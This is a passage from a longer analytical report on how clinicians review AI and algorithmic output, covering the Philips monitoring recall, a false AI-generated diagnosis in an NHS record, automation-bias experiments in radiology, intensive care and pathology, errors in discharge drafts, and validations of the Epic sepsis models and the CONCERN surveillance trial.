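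The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) attributes the failure to a disabled analysis step. The algorithm had identified these abnormal rhythms, and trained people were available to review them, but the rhythms did not reach the reviewers. A clinician who received a report that listed no arrhythmia could not tell whether none had occurred or a technician had never seen it. The FDA does not describe the algorithm as AI, but an AI system that sends its findings to human reviewers could fail in the same way.

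Philips wrote to its customers on 18 December 2024, five months after the affected period ended and up to 29 months after the first missed events. The FDA announced the problem on 13 January 2025, according to ACC's *FDA Update* (2025), and placed it in its most serious recall class. The FDA had received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to it. The recall record lists about 130,000 units and 41,282 customers, all served by a single copy of the software, so one wrong setting could affect patients across the United States.

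These were outpatients. The FDA notes that the service is not intended for people with potentially life-threatening arrhythmias who need monitoring in hospital. A nurse on a ward might have noticed that a patient looked faint, but an irregular heartbeat at home could go untreated until the patient felt ill enough to seek help.

The FDA recorded the cause as "use error", a determination it can revise until the recall closes. That category suggests a mistake in how someone operated the software, which is compatible with Philips (2025) calling the fault a "software configuration issue". Philips also says it found the problem proactively and acted quickly on safety signals. Neither the company nor the FDA gives the date of discovery, so we can't tell how much of the delay was spent finding the fault and how much was spent responding to it. Some patients' events had by then gone unreviewed for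 more than two years.

The letters did not complete the correction, because clinicians still had to log on to a website, look through a list of their patients and choose whose recordings Philips should process again. Any newly discovered urgent event would appear in a summary report and not trigger the usual urgent call. Philips left it to the clinicians to tell their patients.

### When someone spots the error but does not correct it

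A healthy man in his twenties, who did not have diabetes, received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traces the invitation to his general practice in London, which used an AI tool called Annie to summarise incoming documents. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but Annie's summary listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, along with drugs and their doses, and an invented hospital address in "Health City".

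According to an NHS representative, the staff member reviewing the summary noticed the errors and prepared a corrected version, but was distracted and saved the original instead. The delay before someone recognised the error was short, but the false diagnosis stayed in the record and presumably led to the screening invitation. The day after the patient opened the letter, a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis and went through his history with him. He then requested his full records and found that the entry was attributed to Annie.

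The man was briefly worried but had no reported physical harm, and as a general practice patient he had time to query a letter. A hospital patient with the same false entry might receive a diabetes drug that evening. The NHS representative called the case a one-off human error. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when software produces completely inaccurate summaries. This second view is more convincing, because a reviewer who must rewrite an entire summary has more chances to save the wrong one. Anyone who reopened the saved record would have seen the mistake within seconds.

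## Why clinicians accept wrong output when they review it

The staff member who reviewed Annie's summary at least noticed that it was wrong, but the doctors in the insulin, fluid and morphine cases approved the orders without noticing the errors. Each doctor could have found the error within minutes by looking through the record or talking to the patient.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other available evidence. It leads clinicians to act on wrong advice from the system (errors of commission) or to fail to act because the system gave no warning (errors of omission). The next section covers errors of omission.

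An error of commission also makes later detection harder. Once the doctor has approved 30 units of insulin, the nurse who gives the dose at ten o'clock sees a doctor's order, which she has less reason to question than a suggestion from software.

### Automation bias, complacency, anchoring and reasonable trust

The doctor who approved the insulin could have gone wrong in several ways, and the signature on the order would not show which. Suppose a note on the same screen said that the patient's steroid had stopped that morning. If the doctor read the note but approved 30 units anyway because he assumed the tool had allowed for it, that was automation bias. If he never read the note because the tool had been right for months, he was complacent, meaning that he checked less than the risk called for. If he spotted the steroid problem but cut the dose only to 26 units, when he would have chosen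 18 on his own, that was anchoring, the tendency to adjust a suggested answer too little.

The clinician may also have acted reasonably. If the tool is right 99 times in 100, nothing on the screen looks odd and three other wards are calling, it makes sense to approve the dose. When the dose turns out to be wrong, hindsight can make that decision look like bias.

A hospital that wants fewer wrong approvals needs to know why its clinicians make them. Teaching doctors about the limits of software won't help those who have no time to open the notes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a better habit called calibrated reliance, in which the clinician forms a view before consulting the system, treats the output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors the judgement of the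 clinician, who settles disagreements by deferring to the software. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale, but nobody has measured where real clinicians fall on it.

### Why careful people stop checking

Suppose a proper check of an insulin recommendation takes three minutes, because the doctor has to open the medication list, the notes and the recent blood sugars. If 1% of recommendations are harmful, as in the earlier example, a doctor will spend an average of five hours checking for each harmful one found. That time is worth spending to avoid an intensive care admission, but it is spread over 100 checks, and 99 of them find nothing harmful.

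If an AI system's output is right 99 times out of 100, a doctor who skips the check sees no harm those 99 times. The other time, the patient gets worse hours later, often under a different doctor, and the team blames something else, such as her appetite. A doctor who has stopped checking may therefore never learn that checking mattered.

To verify an AI-drafted summary fully, a doctor has to read the notes behind it, which is much of the work of writing one. Checking therefore uses up much of the time the tool is meant to save. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues tested AI drafts with emergency doctors at a South Korean hospital. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. Half a minute is long enough to check that a short note makes sense, but hardly long enough to compare it with the chart.

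Other doctors have saved less time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, in which 17 eye doctors wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and took longer on referrals. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

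A doctor who can't check everything will check what looks wrong, and so tends to miss plausible errors. If the fluid tool had recommended 20 litres instead of two, the doctor would have stopped at once. Language models make errors in written records harder to spot, because they phrase false statements as fluently as true ones.

### The mammogram experiment and the study of biased AI

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published a well-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

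| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced. They still misjudged over half of those cases. The radiologists didn't read the images without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 cases they would have got right by themselves.

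A randomised study of 457 American clinicians, also from 2023, did include a baseline. The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute breathing failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI help, they were right about 73% of the time. Some then saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that the biased predictions cut accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and that explanations based on the X-ray image did not significantly reduce this loss.

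Judging an AI's explanation takes time and skill, just as judging its prediction does, and a clinician who doesn't doubt the prediction has little reason to study the explanation. Explanations may therefore help clinicians spot bad reasoning less than hospitals and regulators had hoped.

Later research suggests that training has limits too. Sánchez cites a trial in which a language model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez rates the overall evidence of harm as limited, because it comes from single or weakly designed studies, and concludes that the size and duration of the effect remain unknown. Researchers have also tried withholding some of a model's recommendations so that clinicians can't follow them, which a later section examines.

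### The intensive care simulation

Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care unit at Imperial College London. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six invented patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses.

For each patient, the doctor wrote down an hourly dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, before seeing the AI recommendation. The researchers had written all six recommendations, and two were unsafe because they called for extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctor could then revise the dose and ask for a second opinion, and finally had to say whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

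The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes the cases in which they asked for a second opinion, which would probably have led to the same result. About six unsafe recommendations got past both safeguards. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 65% of the time, compared with 25% for senior doctors, but a junior doctor covering four wards at night may have nobody to ask.

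The eye tracking showed that the doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 960 times after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 700 after a safe one. But they didn't put significantly more effort into the AI's explanation, and they didn't go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to work out what was wrong. They had already chosen a dose, so they may have needed only to compare it with the AI's.

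A doctor who rejects a dose without asking why the software recommended it protects that patient but does little to shorten the time it takes to trace the fault. The doctor can report only that the dose looked odd, and the next patient may get a recommendation based on the same bad data.

Doctors also revised their own prescriptions in 46% of all cases after seeing the AI's figure. The average noradrenaline dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe recommendations and by 0.01 after safe ones, which is what anchoring on an extreme figure would produce. Fluid doses, however, shifted less after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Where unsafe advice had a clear influence, that influence seemed to disappear once the researchers left out the doctors who had asked for senior help. A senior colleague might therefore have corrected the dose before it reached a real patient.

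In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had planned to stop the recommendation but accepted it after the nurse pressed them. The effect could be larger on a real ward, because a junior doctor often has good reason to defer to an experienced nurse. The nurse may also be repeating the recommendation on the screen, in which case the doctor mistakes a repeated error for independent agreement.

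### Two kinds of error in discharge documents

Clinicians reviewing a drafted record seldom have a single number to compare. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial of 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned the children to documents that staff assembled from templates or documents that a language model drafted and a doctor reviewed. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

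The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were reading them. They removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the notes, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

An unsupported addition is easy to notice because it is new. If a draft mentions a penicillin allergy that nobody discussed, a doctor who saw the child an hour ago can catch it from memory. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it starts from something in the notes. Suppose a doctor writes "D/C ibuprofen", meaning that the family should discontinue it, and the draft reads "discharged on ibuprofen". The doctor remembers that ibuprofen came up, and the sentence looks normal in a discharge document. The draft no longer contains the abbreviation, so nothing on the page shows that it was ambiguous. To catch the mistake, the doctor would have to go back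 to the original note.

The phrase "female genital circumcision" in the Kenyan records was the same type of error, but it was odd enough to stand out, and most wrong expansions probably aren't. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 22 errors of each kind, all from one hospital, but the gap between 18 and six is wide.

Yesil argues that the number of edits is a poor measure of safety because it leaves out the errors doctors miss. A doctor who rewrites three clumsy sentences would seem thorough by that measure, even after overlooking the ibuprofen.

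Four unsupported additions and 16 wrong expansions stayed in the final records, but assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 records doctors would rely on. Families understood the AI-assisted documents about as well as the others. These results are good news for this department, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such records could still be as high as about one in 20. Wrong expansions would also be more likely to cause harm for an older patient leaving a ward with ten drugs.

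Review can remove many errors, but missing information is harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the Stanford pilot of nightly summaries, TechTarget puts omissions at 25%, inaccuracies at 20% and hallucinations (invented content) at 2%. If other hospitals see a similar mix, hallucinations are the rarest of the three errors as well as the easiest for reviewers to catch.

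### The lung pathology trial

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou, China, examined tissue slides from 658 cases twice, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in only 15 cases, so the pathologists saw a wrong diagnosis in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Their accuracy rose from 83.2% without the AI to 91.7% with it.

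When the AI was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%). Each pathologist had also read every case without help, and in 81 of those 93 readings the unaided diagnosis had been wrong too, so the rate is not as bad as it looks beside the mammogram experiment. In the other 12, a pathologist who had been right alone adopted the AI's wrong answer. Guo and colleagues class these 12, or 0.2% of all assisted readings, as harm, though the readings were part of an experiment and didn't affect patients' care.

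The 0.2% figure understates how readily the reviewers accepted the AI's errors. They had a right answer to abandon for the AI's wrong one in only 34 readings, and they switched in 12 of those, or 35%. Some switching is ordinary inconsistency, since a pathologist who reads the same slide twice may reach different answers. But when the pathologist had been right alone and the AI was also right, the second answer was wrong in only 20 of 4,347 readings, or 0.5%. The AI tended to make mistakes on harder slides, where people are also less consistent, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.5% and 35%.

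The 81 readings in which both the pathologist and the AI were wrong point to a different problem. If a case is too difficult for a pathologist to identify the tumour unaided, they have no correct answer to compare with the AI's, and more time might not help. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic failure as biased thinking does, and that attempts to train doctors out of biases have had inconsistent results.

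Those 81 readings also matter for counting AI-caused harm. Guo and colleagues compared pathologists using the AI with the same pathologists working alone, but measuring AI-caused deterioration requires comparing a wrong output with a correct one. When pathologists had been wrong alone and the AI was right, they reached the right answer with its help 59% of the time. At that rate, correct output would have led to the right answer in about 48 of the 81 readings. Adding the 12 switches gives about 60 wrong diagnoses that correct output would have prevented, or roughly 1% of all readings. This estimate may be high, because pathologists might accept fewer corrections on harder slides.

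All 15 of the software's errors fell in the third of cases where its estimated probability was lowest, but the screen didn't show the pathologists that probability. They therefore had no reason to take more care over those cases than over the others. With the AI they worked faster overall, in a median of 76 seconds instead of 95, and rated their confidence at 9.1 out of 10 instead of 8.3.

Guo and colleagues also propose letting a confident AI diagnosis of cancer replace the second pathologist's review. In a separate group of 271 patients whose tissue was examined during surgery, that rule would have removed the second review for 225. Two of the 225 had benign tissue that the AI called malignant. The first pathologist would still have signed each diagnosis. Relying on that pathologist alone looks risky, because in a trial pathologists gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where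 the AI was wrong.

### Rejecting good advice

Pathologists in the same trial more often made the opposite mistake of not following correct AI output. In 324 readings, the pathologist was wrong alone and still wrong after seeing the AI's correct answer, which is 27 times the number of harmful switches. In the intensive care simulation, doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

Sánchez describes an even wider gap in a trial of diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a 2023 language model, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access mostly didn't benefit from its better answers.

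In routine care at the Kenyan clinics, clinicians followed harmful advice at least partly in 67 consultations, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin report 118 in which an existing risk was fully removed.

Telling clinicians to distrust AI in general would therefore probably do harm where the system is accurate. The count of 27 to one can't establish this for every tool, because it treats all mistakes as equally serious. Another test may correct a wrong tumour type before treatment starts, while a wrong insulin dose acts within hours. A hospital could reasonably accept that clinicians will reject some good advice from a dosing tool if they also approve fewer dangerous doses. Most of all, it needs clinicians to doubt the output when it is wrong, but in most of these studies they had little to help them recognise those cases.

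### Why the results differ so much

| Setting | How often the output was wrong | What clinicians did with wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram experiment | 12 of 40 cases (30%) | Gave the right rating in 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Intensive care simulation | 2 of 6 recommendations (33%) | Stopped 83% |
| Discharge drafts (Yesil) | 44 errors of two kinds in 58 drafts | Removed 18 of 22 additions and corrected 6 of 22 expansions |
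| Lung pathology (Guo and colleagues) | 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%) | Gave the right diagnosis in 22% |
| Kenyan clinics | 115 of 1,469 consultations (8%) | Did not act on 48 of 115 |

Part of the spread comes from differences in how often the AI was wrong. The share of outputs that turn a right decision into a wrong one is e × r × s, where e is how often the AI is wrong, r is how often the clinician would have been right alone in those cases, and s is how often clinicians who would have been right switch to the AI's answer. In the lung trial, this is 0.023 × 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.2%. With the same r and s but the mammogram experiment's AI error rate of 30%, it would have been about 3%.

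The value of r can also vary with the study design. Researchers who plant errors can put them in cases that a competent reader would get right, so there are more correct answers for clinicians to abandon. Real systems may fail mostly on hard cases, as the lung system did. If r also rose to 0.8, the share would reach about 8%, roughly 40 times the figure in the lung trial, even though clinicians would be no more inclined to follow the AI.

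Intensive care doctors did much better than radiologists, but about a third of the output was wrong in both experiments, so the error rate can't explain the difference. The tasks were different. The intensive care doctors had committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, and the unsafe doses were extreme. The radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image, and a rating one or two steps too high on a scale of suspicion doesn't look absurd. The intensive care doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on current patients, and the researchers asked them directly whether they would stop it, a question few approval screens include.

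Because their settings are artificial, experiments could overstate or understate how often clinicians accept wrong output. Participants may be more careful because they know they are being watched, or less careful because they know no patient will be harmed. A high rate of planted errors might also teach them to distrust the tool, which they would rarely learn from one that is wrong 1% of the time. On a ward, interruptions may cause clinicians to miss more errors, but they may also catch some by consulting colleagues, talking to the patient or ordering further tests.

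In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in real breast screening practice, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. Radiologists may have followed some wrong suggestions here too, but the system was right often enough for patients to benefit overall. This is compatible with the result from Dratsch and colleagues, who measured what happens when a suggestion is wrong, because the Swedish trial measured the combined effect of all suggestions.

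None of these studies followed doctors approving drug doses on a general ward at night, so an estimate for that setting has to use rates from other settings. The dosing tool that makes 200 recommendations a day, 1% of them harmful, produces 14 harmful recommendations a week. The estimate assumes that doctors would have chosen a safe dose alone in 80% of those cases. If they switch as often as the pathologists did, the tool turns a safe decision into a harmful one about four times a week. If they follow wrong advice about 80% of the time, as the least experienced radiologists did, it happens about nine times a week.

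## Too many alerts, and silence taken as reassurance

When software that predicts deterioration misses a patient, no alert appears for staff to question, and those who assume the patient is well make an error of omission. The software also flags many patients who are fine, and staff who keep answering false alerts may start to dismiss alerts. A hospital can set the software to alert more readily so that it misses fewer cases, but this also produces more false alerts. Sepsis prediction models are a good example of both problems because so many hospitals use them.

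### What an alert is worth, and what silence is worth

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis or will soon develop it. Its sepsis model has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that it flags 30 of the 50. The model's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 20%, so it flags 150 patients in total, including those 30.

| | Septic | Not septic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
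| Flagged | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

An alert raises the chance that a patient has sepsis from 5% to 20%, which is a good reason to go to the bedside. Silence lowers it to about 2.4%, or 20 in 850. A nurse who takes silence to mean that a patient doesn't have sepsis will be right 830 times out of 850, so she will seldom see a case that proves her wrong. But the 20 patients she is wrong about make up 40% of the sepsis cases in the hospital.

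The positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis and the model's sensitivity and specificity were unchanged, it would flag six of them along with about 125 patients who didn't have sepsis, so fewer than 5% of its alerts would be correct. A hospital therefore can't assume that another hospital's figure will apply to its own patients.

### How false alerts and silence combine

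At the rates in the first example, a nurse who looks after five patients per shift would get about one correct alert and four false ones every seven shifts. Dismissing an alert, like skipping the check on a dosing tool, usually has no bad consequence. A false alert can do harm, though, if staff treat it as an order, as a later section shows with a dialysis patient.

The same patient can set off alert after alert, because the software keeps recalculating the risk. Hospitals can mute further alerts for some hours after the first, but then staff get no alert if the patient gets worse during that time. Suppose a fast pulse caused by pain sets off an alert at ten in the evening. If the patient develops sepsis at one in the morning, an eight-hour mute will hold back the next alert until six.

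Dismissed alerts and misplaced reassurance can together cause a hospital to detect sepsis later after installing a model that was accurate enough to help. Suppose, using invented figures for staff behaviour, that without the software staff would recognise 35 of the 50 septic patients in time, or 70%. With the software, they act on 24 of the 30 correct alerts and dismiss the other six. They also watch the 850 unflagged patients less closely, so they recognise only eight of the 20 septic patients among them in time, instead of 14. They now reach 32 patients in time, three fewer than before. If they had acted on every alert and watched the unflagged patients as closely as they used to, they would have reached 44.

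### The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the best-known early test, examined 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that at an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of these cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, it flagged nearly one stay in five and still missed about 1,800 cases of sepsis.

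Two county emergency departments had similar trouble with this version in 2023. Of 145,885 visits, 5,433 involved sepsis, and no alert appeared in 3,180 of those (59%). The median lead time was zero minutes, so about half the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis, and a doctor who had waited for one would often have lost time.

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A model can look accurate and still warn too late if it relies on signs that doctors are already worried. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. The orders enter the electronic record, and the patient's score rises at half past twelve. At three o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the score with the diagnosis will count this as a correct prediction made two and a half hours early, even though the doctor suspected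 sepsis half an hour before the score rose.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered for the first version of Epic's model, which used antibiotics as an input. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers assessed the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. The ranking figure is the chance that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

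| Scores included | Ranking | Septic patients flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the patients developed sepsis, so in the last row doctors could learn nothing about a patient's risk from an alert or from the lack of one.

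Some of the drop occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a basic model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its ranking score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Epic's reliance on doctors' suspicions probably explains part of the difference.

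This reliance can make an error of omission harder to correct. If doctors don't suspect sepsis, nobody orders the tests, and the score stays low. The low score then gives them another reason not to suspect it. The intensive care model in Bern had a similar weakness with lactate tests.

Kamran and colleagues warn that if clinicians followed the model, the 80% of septic patients it failed to flag might not get timely monitoring and treatment. They did not measure whether clinicians at Michigan watched unflagged patients less closely, so the case for errors of omission here depends on how many patients the model missed and on a plausible account of how staff respond when the model sends no alert.

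### The current version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

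| Health system | Ranking | Threshold score | Alerts that were correct | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

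The new version outperformed the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's ranking scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct.

Sites differ greatly. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or send far more alerts than it intended. The model also worked better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Ward patients are harder to assess because many already have abnormal readings for other reasons. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at nine hospitals in and around Boston and found the same pattern when they looked eight hours ahead. The ranking was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

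The two alert columns differ because they use different time windows. In the first, an alert counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. The second counts only sepsis within the next 12 hours, which matters more to a nurse deciding whom to see tonight. By that measure, staff would have to evaluate or mute 21 to 35 alerts for each case, including repeated alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

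Changing the threshold doesn't remove the problem. At the Boston hospitals, a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases produced alerts that were correct 20% of the time, as in the example of 1,000 patients. A lower threshold caught 82% of cases, but only 11% of its alerts were correct. For every 1,000 visits, the lower threshold would flag about 124 more patients, roughly seven of whom would have sepsis. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that catching 60% of cases might reasonably balance useful warnings against alert fatigue.

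The 60% sensitivity also overstates how often the model gave a usable warning, because Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in the first hour before a blood count was available. The model can't give a reliable score in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are included, the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of cases there.

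The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom the model missed and doctors never treated for sepsis would count as not having it. This method can't detect such misses, which would be the worst errors of omission.

The new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. At the four health systems, its ranking fell by no more than 0.03 when the researchers measured it against the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. In Boston, it did not fall when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, so some of the model's accuracy may still come from patients a doctor has begun to worry about. These results may also drift as patients and working practices change,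 which a later section covers.

### Epic's reply

Researchers at Northwell Health in New York combined 22 independent tests of Epic's prediction tools and found that the sepsis model had an average ranking score of 0.65, lower than Epic had reported. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of those tests used first-generation models. The spokesperson said the current sepsis model accounts for differences between hospitals and has been validated at four health systems.

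Epic is right that the old results are a poor guide to the new version, but the validation it cited also found that most alerts were false and that performance varied widely. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

Epic had earlier told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation chooses its own threshold and that a lower one gives earlier alerts. That is true, but a lower threshold also gives more false alerts. The hospital in the study by Kamran and colleagues used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, so an unusually high threshold cannot explain the study's poor results.

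### Evidence that surveillance can shorten detection

For patients whom the new version flagged correctly, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. On a ward where nurses take readings every six hours, that lead could matter a great deal, but only if someone sees the alert, believes it and treats the patient.

Even the first version may have helped. Dutta and colleagues describe a study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after one hospital introduced an alert based on that version. The study used billing codes to identify sepsis, so if staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no patient had done better.

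A randomised trial of the CONCERN system provides stronger evidence. CONCERN estimates risk from how nurses chart. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check more often and at unusual times, and to add comments. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model turns the frequency and timing of those checks into an hourly score. Doctors and nurses see the result as green, yellow or red.

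The trial, published in April 2025, covered 60,893 hospital encounters, according to Liu in JournalFeed. The researchers randomly assigned whole groups of patients, not individuals, to care with or without the tool (cluster randomisation). The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) reports that the trial took place in two large health systems and that patients whose care teams had CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of death. This figure compares the risk of dying at any given moment during the stay, so it doesn't mean that 35.6% fewer patients died.

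A 2026 correction changed at least one of the trial's other results. AMIA had reported that CONCERN shortened the average stay by more than half a day. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected reduction as about 4%, or roughly five hours in a five-day stay. The 35.6% figure comes from reports published before the correction.

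Unexpected transfers to intensive care were more common with CONCERN. Either harm or earlier recognition of deterioration could explain the increase, but the lower risk of death makes earlier recognition more likely.

Other trials have been less encouraging. Yin and colleagues combined randomised trials of three kinds of surveillance outside intensive care. Six trials, with 13,716 observations, reported deaths in hospital or within 30 days.

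| Type of surveillance | Odds ratio for death | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules or scores | 0.91 | 0.35–2.30 |
| Predictive models | 1.22 | 0.61–2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 | 0.36–1.29 |

The ranges are so wide that each type could prevent many deaths or cause many. This calculation excludes CONCERN, which also covered intensive care units, although it was more than four times as large as the six trials together. SCREEN, a trial of electronic sepsis screening, counted hospital deaths over 90 days, so Yin and colleagues included it only in a separate analysis. Adding it moved the estimate for fixed rules to 0.86 and narrowed the range to 0.53–1.41, which still includes no effect.

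A 2026 trial of an AI display called CoMET was hard to interpret because clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds where the display was on. Comparing beds with and without the display would therefore make the tool look worse than it was.

### What separates the tools that helped

Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a 2013 trial with 19,116 patients at one American hospital, in which the software reliably identified patients who later died or went to intensive care. It sent the alerts to a nurse manager, and patients did no better than those whose alerts nobody received. When the person alerted must find the right nurse, who must then persuade a doctor, the delay can easily use up the time gained by the early warning.

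CONCERN and Epic's first sepsis model both drew on what clinicians already suspected. Epic's model detected doctors' suspicions from their orders and returned them to doctors as a warning, while CONCERN detected nurses' unease and showed it to the whole team. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, a paper by CONCERN's developers, explains that nurses write down their concerns throughout the record but that other staff rarely look at these notes. A doctor who sees a patient turn red in CONCERN may therefore be learning of a concern the nurse has had for two hours.

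Yin and colleagues suggest that an accurate model may also fail to help because nobody is clearly responsible for responding, clinicians don't trust the output, or the output arrives after they have recognised the problem. They also note that some systems send alerts directly to staff while others wait for someone to look at a display. The trials did not compare these features with one another, so they don't show which matters most. CONCERN suggests that a display can work without interrupting anyone, which would also reduce the burden of alerts.

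Clinicians can still make errors of omission with a coloured display. If a nurse has too many patients to make extra checks, CONCERN has fewer signs of her concern to detect, and a patient who is getting worse may stay green. A doctor could then wrongly take the green display to mean that the nurse isn't worried.

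## Why a worsening patient seldom leads staff to suspect the system

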